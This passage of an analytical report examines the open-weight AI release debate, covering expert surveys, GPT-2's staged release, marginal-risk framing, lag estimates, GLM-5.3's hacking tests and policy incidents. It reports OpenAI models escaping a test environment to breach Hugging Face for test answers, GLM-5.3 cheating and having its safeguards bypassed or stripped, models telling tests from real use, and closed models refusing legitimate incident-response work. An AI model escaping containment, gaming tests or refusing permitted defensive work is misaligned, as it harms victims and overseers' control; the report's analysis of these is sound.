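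The larger problem is that the GovAI team chose the experts itself. It leaned towards people with a record in AI safety and governance, and acknowledged a probable bias towards people it already knew. Five of the seven authors later co-wrote the paper with Seger. Another 41 people were invited but did not reply, so support for the open-sourcing statement among everyone invited could be anywhere from 47%, if all of them disagreed, to 91%, if all of them agreed. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, but the survey data cannot confirm this.

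### The public comments of 2024

The balance looked very different a year later. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for public comments on open-weight models. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had sent in a comment himself, sorted the 332 responses for Hyperdimensional. He gave all of them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and large portions to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Both models estimated that roughly 80% of the comments broadly favoured open-source AI.

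Ball did not have time to check the estimates by hand, and his own impression was closer to 70%. The difference is about 33 of the 332 comments, and he found some comments ambiguous. The figure also measures a general attitude, since commenters answered a long list of questions rather than voting on one proposal.

The commenters included trade groups, universities, think tanks, private individuals and companies, with technology firms over-represented among the companies. Supporters came from across American politics. The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Civil Liberties Union both wrote in favour of open models, for different reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions, though they would have gained commercially from them. This breadth is probably better evidence than the percentage, because counting comments gives a national business federation the same weight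 as one individual.

The 84% from 2023 and the 80% from 2024 come from different people answering different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that experts moved from caution to openness within a year. Many of the favourable commenters also wanted the most advanced models closed at first, which is close to what Seger and her co-authors had recommended.

### Closed first, open later

More recently, researchers have tried to turn that overlap into a procedure. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels finished *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and released it as a preprint in February 2026. It proposes a tiered approach, with stricter conditions for publishing the weights of more capable models. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add that in some high-stakes fields, only verified users might receive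 the weights, for approved purposes.

They want common standards because each developer currently decides alone whether a model is safe to release. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested it by training it to carry out malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests, so outsiders could not tell whether those models were as safe.

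The tiered proposals go further than the 2023 paper in linking release to how well society is prepared. For example, a model that could help someone make a virus is less dangerous if companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders properly. But the proposals do not settle the hardest parts, which are the capability at which each tier begins and how to stop verified users from sharing the file. Protections built into the model do not yet solve the sharing problem. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, mentions a recent preprint which found that no current method withstands every attempt to tamper with a model.

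According to the same summary, many experts now favour staged release, but it gives no count. The idea was popular well before 2026. OpenAI had tried a version of it with GPT-2, and nine in ten of GovAI's respondents supported staged deployment in 2023. Staged release may have become more prominent since then without winning many new supporters.

### Individual changes of mind

Alexander is the clearest example of someone who changed his position and explained why. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he described himself as neutral. He wrote that in OpenAI's early days he had not known about "compute, training, or scaling", and had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who obtained them to become a leading developer. In fact, a person who downloads a model can use it but cannot build the next one without enormous computing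 power. Hibbard had raised this objection in 2016, and it was one of the two possibilities that Bostrom had left open.

People who have a model's weights can train it further for particular tasks, so Alexander slightly overstates the point when he writes that they cannot improve it. But they cannot keep pace with the leading companies that way, and he had feared a race among many such developers.

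Another of his reasons was that he put the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would give the developers of the closed models time to warn of a danger and prepare for it. He thought a campaign for a ban would fail and use up the political influence of people worried about superintelligence, and he expected governments to act after the first serious incident. He also saw value in people owning their AI instead of using it on a company's terms. He still doubted that open weights could last, and still thought it foolish to wait for a superintelligent AI to reveal itself. He had mostly changed his view of the technology and his political judgement, and he still feared a loss of control.

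Elizabeth Seger's position has probably moved less than it seems. In October 2026 Newsroom America reported her view, from the same MIT Technology Review article, that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. She was lead author of the 2023 paper on when to withhold models, but that paper had already counted wider control over AI among the main benefits of openness, so she could hold both views without contradiction.

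It is also doubtful that Sutskever changed his mind. He helped found OpenAI, which had promised to share its work, and later called open-sourcing unwise. But in an earlier email, which Willison (2024) reproduces, he already expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and they now disagree about releasing those models openly. Bengio worked in the open for most of his career and still sees open science as generally beneficial. Since 2023, after the abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised him, he has argued that publishing a model's weights becomes too dangerous beyond some level of capability, and that a company should not make the decision alone.

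Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, after concluding that it might overtake people much sooner than he had thought. He has since compared releasing the weights of the largest models to selling nuclear weapons in a shop. His documented change of mind is about how dangerous AI is, and he was not a notable campaigner for open weights before it.

LeCun has defended openness throughout. He argues that a few companies should not control the systems through which people get their information, and he thinks current language models are much less capable than their critics fear. He therefore disagrees with Bengio mainly about how capable these models are and how soon they will become dangerous, and much less about how useful open science has been.

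### Whether "experts shifted"

These changes go in both directions. Bengio became more cautious about release, and Alexander became less opposed to it. Such public changes of mind are a poor sample of expert opinion, because people seldom hear about experts who quietly keep the same view.

Letters and consultations have a similar weakness, since nobody counts the people who chose not to sign or write. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points out that academics, himself included, support open models because their research depends on them. He sees interests on every side. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, while Nvidia gains if many different companies train and run models on its chips. He does not claim that interested parties must be wrong. But if interests determine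 who speaks, the balance of published opinion can shift simply because a new industry or profession joins the debate.

The field has also grown rapidly. NeurIPS received about 1,800 submitted papers in 2015 and more than 21,000 in 2025. Submissions are not a count of researchers, but suppose that the field grew tenfold and nobody left, so that the original members are now a tenth of it. Suppose also that 80% of them favoured openness at the start and only 30% do now, while 60% of the newcomers favour it. Overall support falls from 80% to 57%. By the formula for conversion and membership given earlier, the original members' change of opinion accounts for 0.1 × 50 = 5 points of the fall, and the arrival of newcomers for 0.9 × 20 = 18. In a field that grows this fast, even a large change of opinion among the original members has little effect on overall support.

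The growth of AI governance as a profession makes comparison harder still. Six years after Bostrom found no academic work on the question, 22 people co-wrote a paper about it. The "experts" GovAI surveyed in 2023 came mostly from a field that barely existed in 2015, so there is no earlier group to compare them with.

Attitudes toward safety research in general are the only ones with comparable figures from two dates. In 2016, 47% of machine-learning researchers thought such research should have higher priority, and in 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that 68% did. The definition of safety research changed between the two surveys, which may explain part of the rise.

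## How a jump in capability changes the case for release

ChatGPT and GPT-4, the models that changed Yoshua Bengio's view of release, were capability jumps, which means they could do something important that earlier models could not. Right after a jump, nobody knows how people will use the new ability, so waiting to release the model looks sensible. Once similar models are common, anyone who still wants to wait has to show that waiting prevents harm. OpenAI went through both stages with GPT-2 in nine months.

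### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI trained it in four sizes and at first published only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger models to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. Larger models tend to write more reliably, so OpenAI planned to study the smaller ones before releasing the next size.

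| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's social effects |
| November | About 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code of a detector |

In the meantime OpenAI gave researchers at four institutions access to the larger models, and tests showed that the abilities it was worried about were real. In a Cornell University study, readers found hand-picked fake news stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the figure for real New York Times articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and it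 picked up each ideology fairly quickly.

But events soon supported critic Zachary Lipton's suggestion that withholding GPT-2 might be futile. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, reproduced the model and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. OpenAI had already described how GPT-2 worked, and it accepted that motivated people could now rebuild the model without the weights.

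OpenAI also monitored public forums, where it found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no direct misuse. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little understanding of the technology. OpenAI attributed their interest to the media attention that followed its announcement, so its warning may have prompted some of the discussion. In November it cited "minimal evidence of misuse" as one of its reasons for releasing the two largest models. Although OpenAI had raised the alarm, it was among the first to use the absence of visible harm as an argument for openness.

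Finding no misuse is stronger evidence that none occurred when monitoring was more likely to catch it. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20% chance that amateurs were misusing GPT-2, and that monitoring would have caught them 80% of the time. Finding nothing then cuts the probability of misuse from 20% to about 5%. For a state-backed group that OpenAI would have caught only 10% of the time, finding nothing cuts it from 20% to about 18%. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals.

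The evidence is also weak because the public could download only the smaller versions during most of the monitoring, so the lack of apparent misuse that summer was not a test of the largest one. The delay may even have helped prevent misuse. "GPT-2 turned out to be harmless" is therefore a fair summary of what OpenAI saw, but it is poor evidence that withholding the model was a mistake, and even poorer evidence about stronger models.

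### Harm compared with what?

OpenAI monitored GPT-2 for misuse, but this could not show whether the model gave spammers anything that other tools lacked. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares open models with existing tools to assess their marginal risk, which is central to the debate. The paper covers only deliberate misuse and counts older technologies such as web search among the existing tools.

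*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework in order. Applied to fake news written with GPT-2, the steps would run roughly as follows.

1. Specify the threat. A small group floods social media with invented stories.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models. People can already write fake news by hand.
3. Assess the existing defences. Platforms look at more than the text, for instance at how many accounts share an internet address, and this works whoever wrote the words.
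4. Produce evidence of the marginal risk. The Cornell study goes part of the way. Readers believed GPT-2's best stories about as often as real news, but the comparison was not with a human hoaxer, and only that would show what GPT-2 added.
5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy, which sounds reassuring. But if one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is right about 95% of posts of either kind, only about 16% of the posts it flags will be machine-written.
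6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty. In this case, nobody could see what state-backed groups were doing.

Kapoor and colleagues examined research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, biological weapons and disinformation, and found that most of the studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They thought this partly explained why the debate was so bitter, since researchers had analysed different parts of the problem under different assumptions. For example, a study in which a model explains a dangerous procedure covers the fourth step, but it shows little about marginal risk if the same explanation is in a library book.

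They concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that the risk was low. Which policy follows depends on who has to supply the missing evidence. If developers must show that a release is safe, as 84% of GovAI's respondents wanted in 2023, a gap in the research counts against releasing, but it counts in favour if critics must show that the release is dangerous. The six steps don't settle who has to supply the evidence, so people who agree on every step can still disagree about the release.

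Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues judged that using AI to find software flaws automatically posed a low marginal risk, citing evidence from earlier waves of technology. They added that the risk would change as models and defences changed. Two years later, a model was kept from the public mainly because of its ability to find such flaws.

### Small steps and a moving baseline

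OpenAI made a comparison of this kind when it tested gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained copies of the model to do as well as they could on dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, and these copies performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology they may have been slightly ahead of existing open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that they did not advance the frontier by much.

This was an unusually thorough test for an open release. But comparing a model with those already open is a problem, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that every new open model is 10% more dangerous than the best one before it. No single developer takes a large step, yet after ten releases the danger has grown 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰), and after 24 it has grown almost tenfold. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 uses such a baseline, since it lets the company publish any model weaker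 than the best existing open-weight one.

A developer can reasonably answer that if an equally dangerous model is already on thousands of hard drives, keeping a second one private prevents very little, so the effect of this release is only the small increment. The objection is about the combined effect of all developers' releases. Measuring every model against the tools available on one fixed date would reveal the accumulated danger, but a developer whose model failed that test might still achieve nothing by being the only one to withhold. The objection therefore supports a rule for all developers more strongly than it supports criticism of OpenAI's decision.

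The baseline also reflects only one point in time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm follows, because users keep training the model and can weaken its protections further. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so the results may be misleading from the start. The framework proposes set triggers for retesting. Retesting would help defenders and inform the next release, but it would come too late to recall the weights.

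### How many months withholding buys

Suppose a developer has a model that no open model can match, and an equal open model will appear *L* months later whatever the developer does. Let *h* be the harm that publishing now would add each month, after subtracting the benefits. Then

harm averted by withholding ≤ *h* × *L*

The sign is "at most" because some people would misuse the model even if its weights were withheld, for example through a hosted version. After *L* months, anyone can download an equivalent model, so withholding this one has no further effect.

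Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 10 units a month and that withholding does one-off damage of 50 units, such as lost goodwill among researchers.

| Lag *L* | Harm averted, at most | After the one-off cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 100 | 50 |
| 7 months | 70 | 20 |
| 6 months | 60 | 10 |
| 4 months | 40 | −10 |

A shorter lag therefore weakens the case for withholding, and a four-month lag reverses it. The reversal happens because the one-off cost stays the same however short the lag is. Without that cost, a shorter lag would shrink the harm averted and the benefits lost in the same proportion, so withholding would still come out ahead, but by a smaller margin.

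Real lags are now at the short end of this table. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the general lag between open and closed models at about four months. For hacking, the best public measurement is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. With *h* at 10, the most that withholding could avert fell from between 60 and 100 units to between 40 and 70.

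AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations, and they contain no active defenders. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking and significantly behind the strongest American models. Kimi K3 soon overtook GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests.

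These figures fit the decision of a company with the leading closed model well, but *L* is different for other developers. For the maker of the best open-weight model, *L* is its lead over other open-weight developers, which may be much shorter or longer than four months. For a developer whose model equals one that is already public, *L* is zero.

The assumption that an equally capable model will arrive "whatever the developer does" is also doubtful. Rivals can build on a published model, so withholding it may delay them in catching up. And if every developer publishes because it expects another to, the expectation is partly self-fulfilling.

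An open model and a closed model of equal skill may also differ in how dangerous they are. AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. An attacker with a cheap open model can afford many more attempts, and no developer is monitoring them.

The bigger complication is that defenders can use the delay to prepare. Suppose an open model causes 10 units of harm a month. Over 24 months, publishing immediately causes 240 units, and waiting four months reduces this to 200, so the wait averts 40. If defenders spend those four months repairing software, and this cuts the later harm by a fifth, to 8 units a month, the total falls to 160 and the wait averts 80. The formula's ceiling no longer holds, because the benefit of the delay continues after the open model appears. AISI describes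 the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. A short lag can therefore still be worth having if defenders use it.

### The head start for Mythos Preview

Anthropic relied on this argument when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview was the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level, so it gave trusted defenders access first, through Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

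OpenAI delayed GPT-2's release partly to learn whether anyone would misuse the model. In the case of Mythos Preview, the defenders' findings were evidence of what an attacker could do, and the purpose of waiting was to fix the flaws they had found.

However, flaws still have to be patched after they are found. The Financial Times article *Anthropic's Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences* cites a person close to a leading AI company, who says that finding and exploiting flaws is easier than patching them all in time. People inside Anthropic were also concerned that companies would find more vulnerabilities than they could deal with. If patching is the bottleneck, the 10,000 findings overstate what the head start achieved, and the later harm may fall by much less than the fifth assumed above.

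Others doubted that the model added so much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. Aisle, a security firm that uses AI, claimed that its own system beat Mythos in several tests, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. This marginal-risk argument is a good one when applied to skilled researchers, but it is weaker for people without their skills. Much of Anthropic's concern was that models like this would let those people do what had previously taken an expert.

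Restricting access also means someone must choose who gets it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose the early users of a staged release. Outside testers might otherwise soften their findings for fear of losing access. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic made the choice itself. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai promoted its next model, GLM-5.3, at its August launch by arguing that advanced cyber-defence tools should also reach small security teams and developers of open-source software.

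Open developers had already gained from one restriction. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Z.ai promptly announced an open model. Thorbecke, in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, called the affair an incredible free advertisement. Although the shutdown was unrelated to Project Glasswing, customers who lose a model have the same reason to want one that nobody can switch off.

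### GLM-5.3 and the dispute over it

GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview. Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities and reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. That score was higher than those of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the company's own comparison, covered in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

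Z.ai also staged its release, in a limited way. Selected security partners examined the model for two weeks before anyone could download it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's study of GPT-2, later wrote in her survey of release methods that substantial research during a staged release generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years. Two weeks is short for such research, and far too short for the world's software companies to patch much.

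Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. On ExploitBench, a set of vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes further trials with human researchers. In one, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer, with less than an hour of human attention. In another, a smaller version combined two known flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

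GLM-5.3 refused a plain malicious request, but in Anthropic's simulations simple workarounds got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Removing the trained refusals from the weights left most of the model's other abilities intact, and other developers had published versions altered in this way within days of the launch. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, partly because outsiders do not have Claude's weights and cannot alter them.

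Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from a rule that burdened open ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* raised this, noting that the company was planning to sell shares to the public and had launched two new models shortly after its chief executive called for a slower pace. It added that altered versions of open models are common, which makes the finding about safeguards less surprising, and that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take enormous computing power.

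The commercial interest is real, but it does not explain the results on capability. CAISI's own assessment, published twelve days earlier, found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, about four months behind the American frontier. The computing power required does limit who could run an altered copy, but a criminal gang or a government could rent the machines, and the $20.40 experiment suggests that the smaller version needs much less computing power. That price was for Z.ai's own service, so the cost of running an altered copy elsewhere would differ.

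Supporters of open models mostly answered with a broader case, which *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) summarises. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, and supporters again warn of concentrated power. Some experts compare open models to Linux, an open-source operating system whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. Volunteers can use GLM-5.3 to check their own software, but the comparison fails for the model's safeguards, for the reasons Seger and her co-authors gave in 2023. Anthropic agreed that GLM-5.3 could help cyber defenders.

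The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline. Compared with Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 added almost nothing to what AI could do. But some of the strongest American systems in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users, so an ordinary criminal couldn't use them. The fairer comparison is with what that person could already download. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, in which a model has to take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, Mythos Preview in 6, and the open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none. This suggests that GLM-5.3 was a real advance over earlier open models, though the evidence is only four successes.

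These tests all ran in isolated environments, so they measure what the model can do, not what attackers have done with it. Test scores can also mislead. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks but also broke instructions.

Anthropic repeated Amodei's call for testing and said governments should do it independently. It also asked developers to put safeguards on models with advanced hacking skills.

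### When alarm gives way to familiarity

OpenAI grew less worried about GPT-2 as similar models appeared, but Anthropic grew more worried when an open model caught up with Mythos Preview. They probably reacted differently because of what people had seen by then. Nine months after GPT-2 was announced, its critics could point to a working replica and almost no sign of misuse. Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, there was an open model of similar skill and a list of more than 10,000 real vulnerabilities, many still unfixed.

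A jump in capability seems most likely to push opinion towards restriction when outsiders can see the new ability do something dangerous and no open model has it yet. The case for restriction is stronger still if a delay would give defenders time to finish work they need to do. It is weaker once an equally capable model has been public for some time without visible harm, because continued withholding then has drawbacks and prevents little. Competition can also weaken the case, even without any reassuring evidence. In June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI made its own specialised hacking model more permissive, though it still required organisations to register.

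This interpretation is based on only two episodes, and mainly on the behaviour of companies with products to sell. Nobody surveyed the same experts about release before and after either jump.

The release of GPT-2 is no longer controversial, but people can relax about each model they have got used to and remain just as cautious about the newest one. A survey question about "powerful" models in general might then show no change, even though opinion of the older models had shifted.

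People can also get used to a model too early. If a model had a 5% chance each month of enabling a serious attack, the chance of four months without one would still be about 81%. People would have good reason to feel reassured, but over two years the chance of at least one such attack would be about 71%.

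## What leaks, misuse and accidents did to opinion

Four kinds of incident have put open weights in the news since 2022: the leak of a Meta language model, sexual images of real people, Chinese military researchers' use of Llama, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. By early December 2026, none had led the United States to restrict the publication of weights.

### Why some disasters change policy

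In political science, a focusing event is a sudden event that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed it. Birkland's definition, as explained in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), covers sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of it. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time.

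Kingdon thought an event could change policy only if officials also had a proposal ready to use and a political reason to adopt it. He described problems, proposals and politics as three separate streams, and called the short period when they meet a window of opportunity. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to work out a solution, so the proposal usually has to exist before the event.

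The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also get a lot of attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and his co-authors explain that when an issue is very divisive, each side tries to fill the debate with its own account of the problem. In a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) adds that a large event can become a symbol that each group interprets to suit itself. He also holds that nobody can know how influential an event is until they have watched its effects, and he allowed two years for this in his own work.

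The same four questions apply to each AI incident: what happened, whether open weights caused it, what people demanded, and what changed.

### The LLaMA leak, 2023

In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of LLaMA, its new language model. Within days the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could copy it.

Meta had not meant to publish the weights, so the leak was a failure of restricted access, not of open release. But if Meta had offered researchers only an API, they would have had no weights to leak.

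In the resulting U.S. Senate (2023) letter, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked Mark Zuckerberg nine questions, including how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, whether it had considered an API, and whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to publish. They did not ask Meta to stop releasing models. They accepted that openness helps researchers find flaws and keeps a few companies from dominating AI, and they noted that people had misused the closed ChatGPT too.

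The senators could point to little actual harm. LLaMA would write a note from someone posing as a son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do, and people had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The senators were mainly concerned about what spammers and criminals might do next.

VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, because Congress was then prioritizing AI regulation. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI agency. Congress therefore had a problem to address and some political interest in regulating AI, but the letter did not propose a rule.

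Fortune (2023) reported in March that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak, and Zuckerberg reaffirmed this after the letter. Six weeks later Meta published the weights of Llama 2.

### Sexual images of real people

After Stability AI published its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, people used it to make pornographic images of real people, as the senators mentioned in their letter to Meta. The problem has continued. In a letter of 30 July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face what it would do about WIRED's finding that people were using tools hosted on its site to make sexual images of women and children, which the site's rules prohibit (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

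Open weights contribute more to this harm than to the others. Someone who has an image model's weights can switch off its filter and train it further on photographs of a particular person. Closed models can fail too, and the senators cited a case in which ChatGPT produced obscene content involving children.

Victims and their supporters mostly demanded that the law punish whoever publishes such images and make websites take them down. Congress did both in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which passed almost unanimously. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It also covers real photographs, so open image models were only one reason for it.

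This is the only one of the four cases in which Kingdon's three streams clearly met. The victims were real people, the bill was ready, and hardly anyone in Congress wanted to vote against it. But the law regulates images and the sites that carry them, and developers can still publish the weights of image models.

### Llama and the Chinese military, 2024

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a version of Llama to gather and process military intelligence. The academic papers Reuters relied on did not show that the army was using the tool in the field.

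The researchers could do this because Meta had published the weights. It is less clear how much they gained, since Meta called the version outdated and China already had capable models of its own. The report strengthened the argument for export controls on weights because it suggested that a licence forbidding military use does not stop a foreign army from using them.

Within days of the report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, though it may have already planned to. Two months later, the Biden administration wrote export controls on model weights but exempted weights that developers had already published.

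This is the only case with something close to a poll before and after. The AI Policy Institute polled people on banning exports of powerful models to China once before the report and once after it, and support barely changed. The polls could have missed a modest shift, and a presidential election took place between them, but there is no sign that the report hardened public opinion.

### The breach of Hugging Face, 2026

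Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. When the disclosure was published, Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used, but thought it might have been an unrestricted open-weight model.

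Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to ComplexDiscovery, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when they escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and others, including an unreleased successor, so open weights did not cause the breach.

An open model did help Hugging Face respond to the attack. To reconstruct what happened, the company had to feed an AI model more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. The closed models it tried first, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days.

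Supporters of open weights used this to argue their case. *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (ECNS, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security". *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would have taken away the model that worked.

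Safety advocates drew the opposite lesson. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the breach as the kind of "warning shot" they had long worried about. Once open models catch up with the ones that attacked Hugging Face, anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same.

Each side has a point, but neither lesson follows directly from the breach. Closed developers could solve the refusal problem by giving vetted defenders less restricted accounts, and Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The better argument for open weights is that the stolen credentials in the attack log never left Hugging Face's systems. The safety advocates' forecast about future open models is reasonable given the short lag, but the breach is evidence about how OpenAI isolated its tests, and some security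 researchers blamed a misconfigured test environment.

Another difference Artzi raises is that a victim may want someone to hold responsible. Delangue demanded that OpenAI release complete records of what its models had done and provide $100 million worth of computing power for new defences (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). If criminals had used a downloaded model, no company would have run the attack, and he might have had none to ask.

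Companies that favour open models organised quickly after OpenAI's disclosure. Three days later, many signed the July letter against restrictions, and three days after that, Nvidia announced an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. The alliance includes 36 other companies, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. This fits the pattern described in Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), in which interest groups mobilise after an event and try to widen the issue or contain it.

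The law had changed little by the end of the year. Zhou (2026) found no general ban on Chinese open-weight models in mid-October (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, but their investigation had begun in April, three months before the breach, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Smalley (2026) describes a concern that Chinese models would be slow and costly to remove once American companies had built them into their products (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still asking lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers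 to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Alexander's prediction

In August 2026 Scott Alexander predicted on Astral Codex Ten that open models would be restricted after the first serious harm. He thinks the public resents preparing for a disaster and then overreacts after one happens, citing September 11, Covid and the Hugging Face breach. He expects criminals to use an open model for hacking that costs billions of dollars, after which "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He thinks an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would have the same effect.

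He therefore saw no reason to campaign for restrictions in advance. His rule is to use political influence on prevention only if waiting for the first warning would be too late. A superintelligent AI meets this condition, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. Criminal hacking does not, because governments would act long before the internet became unusable. He argued that bioterrorism doesn't meet it either, because a small attack should come first and alarm everyone. The median death toll of the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists is zero, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

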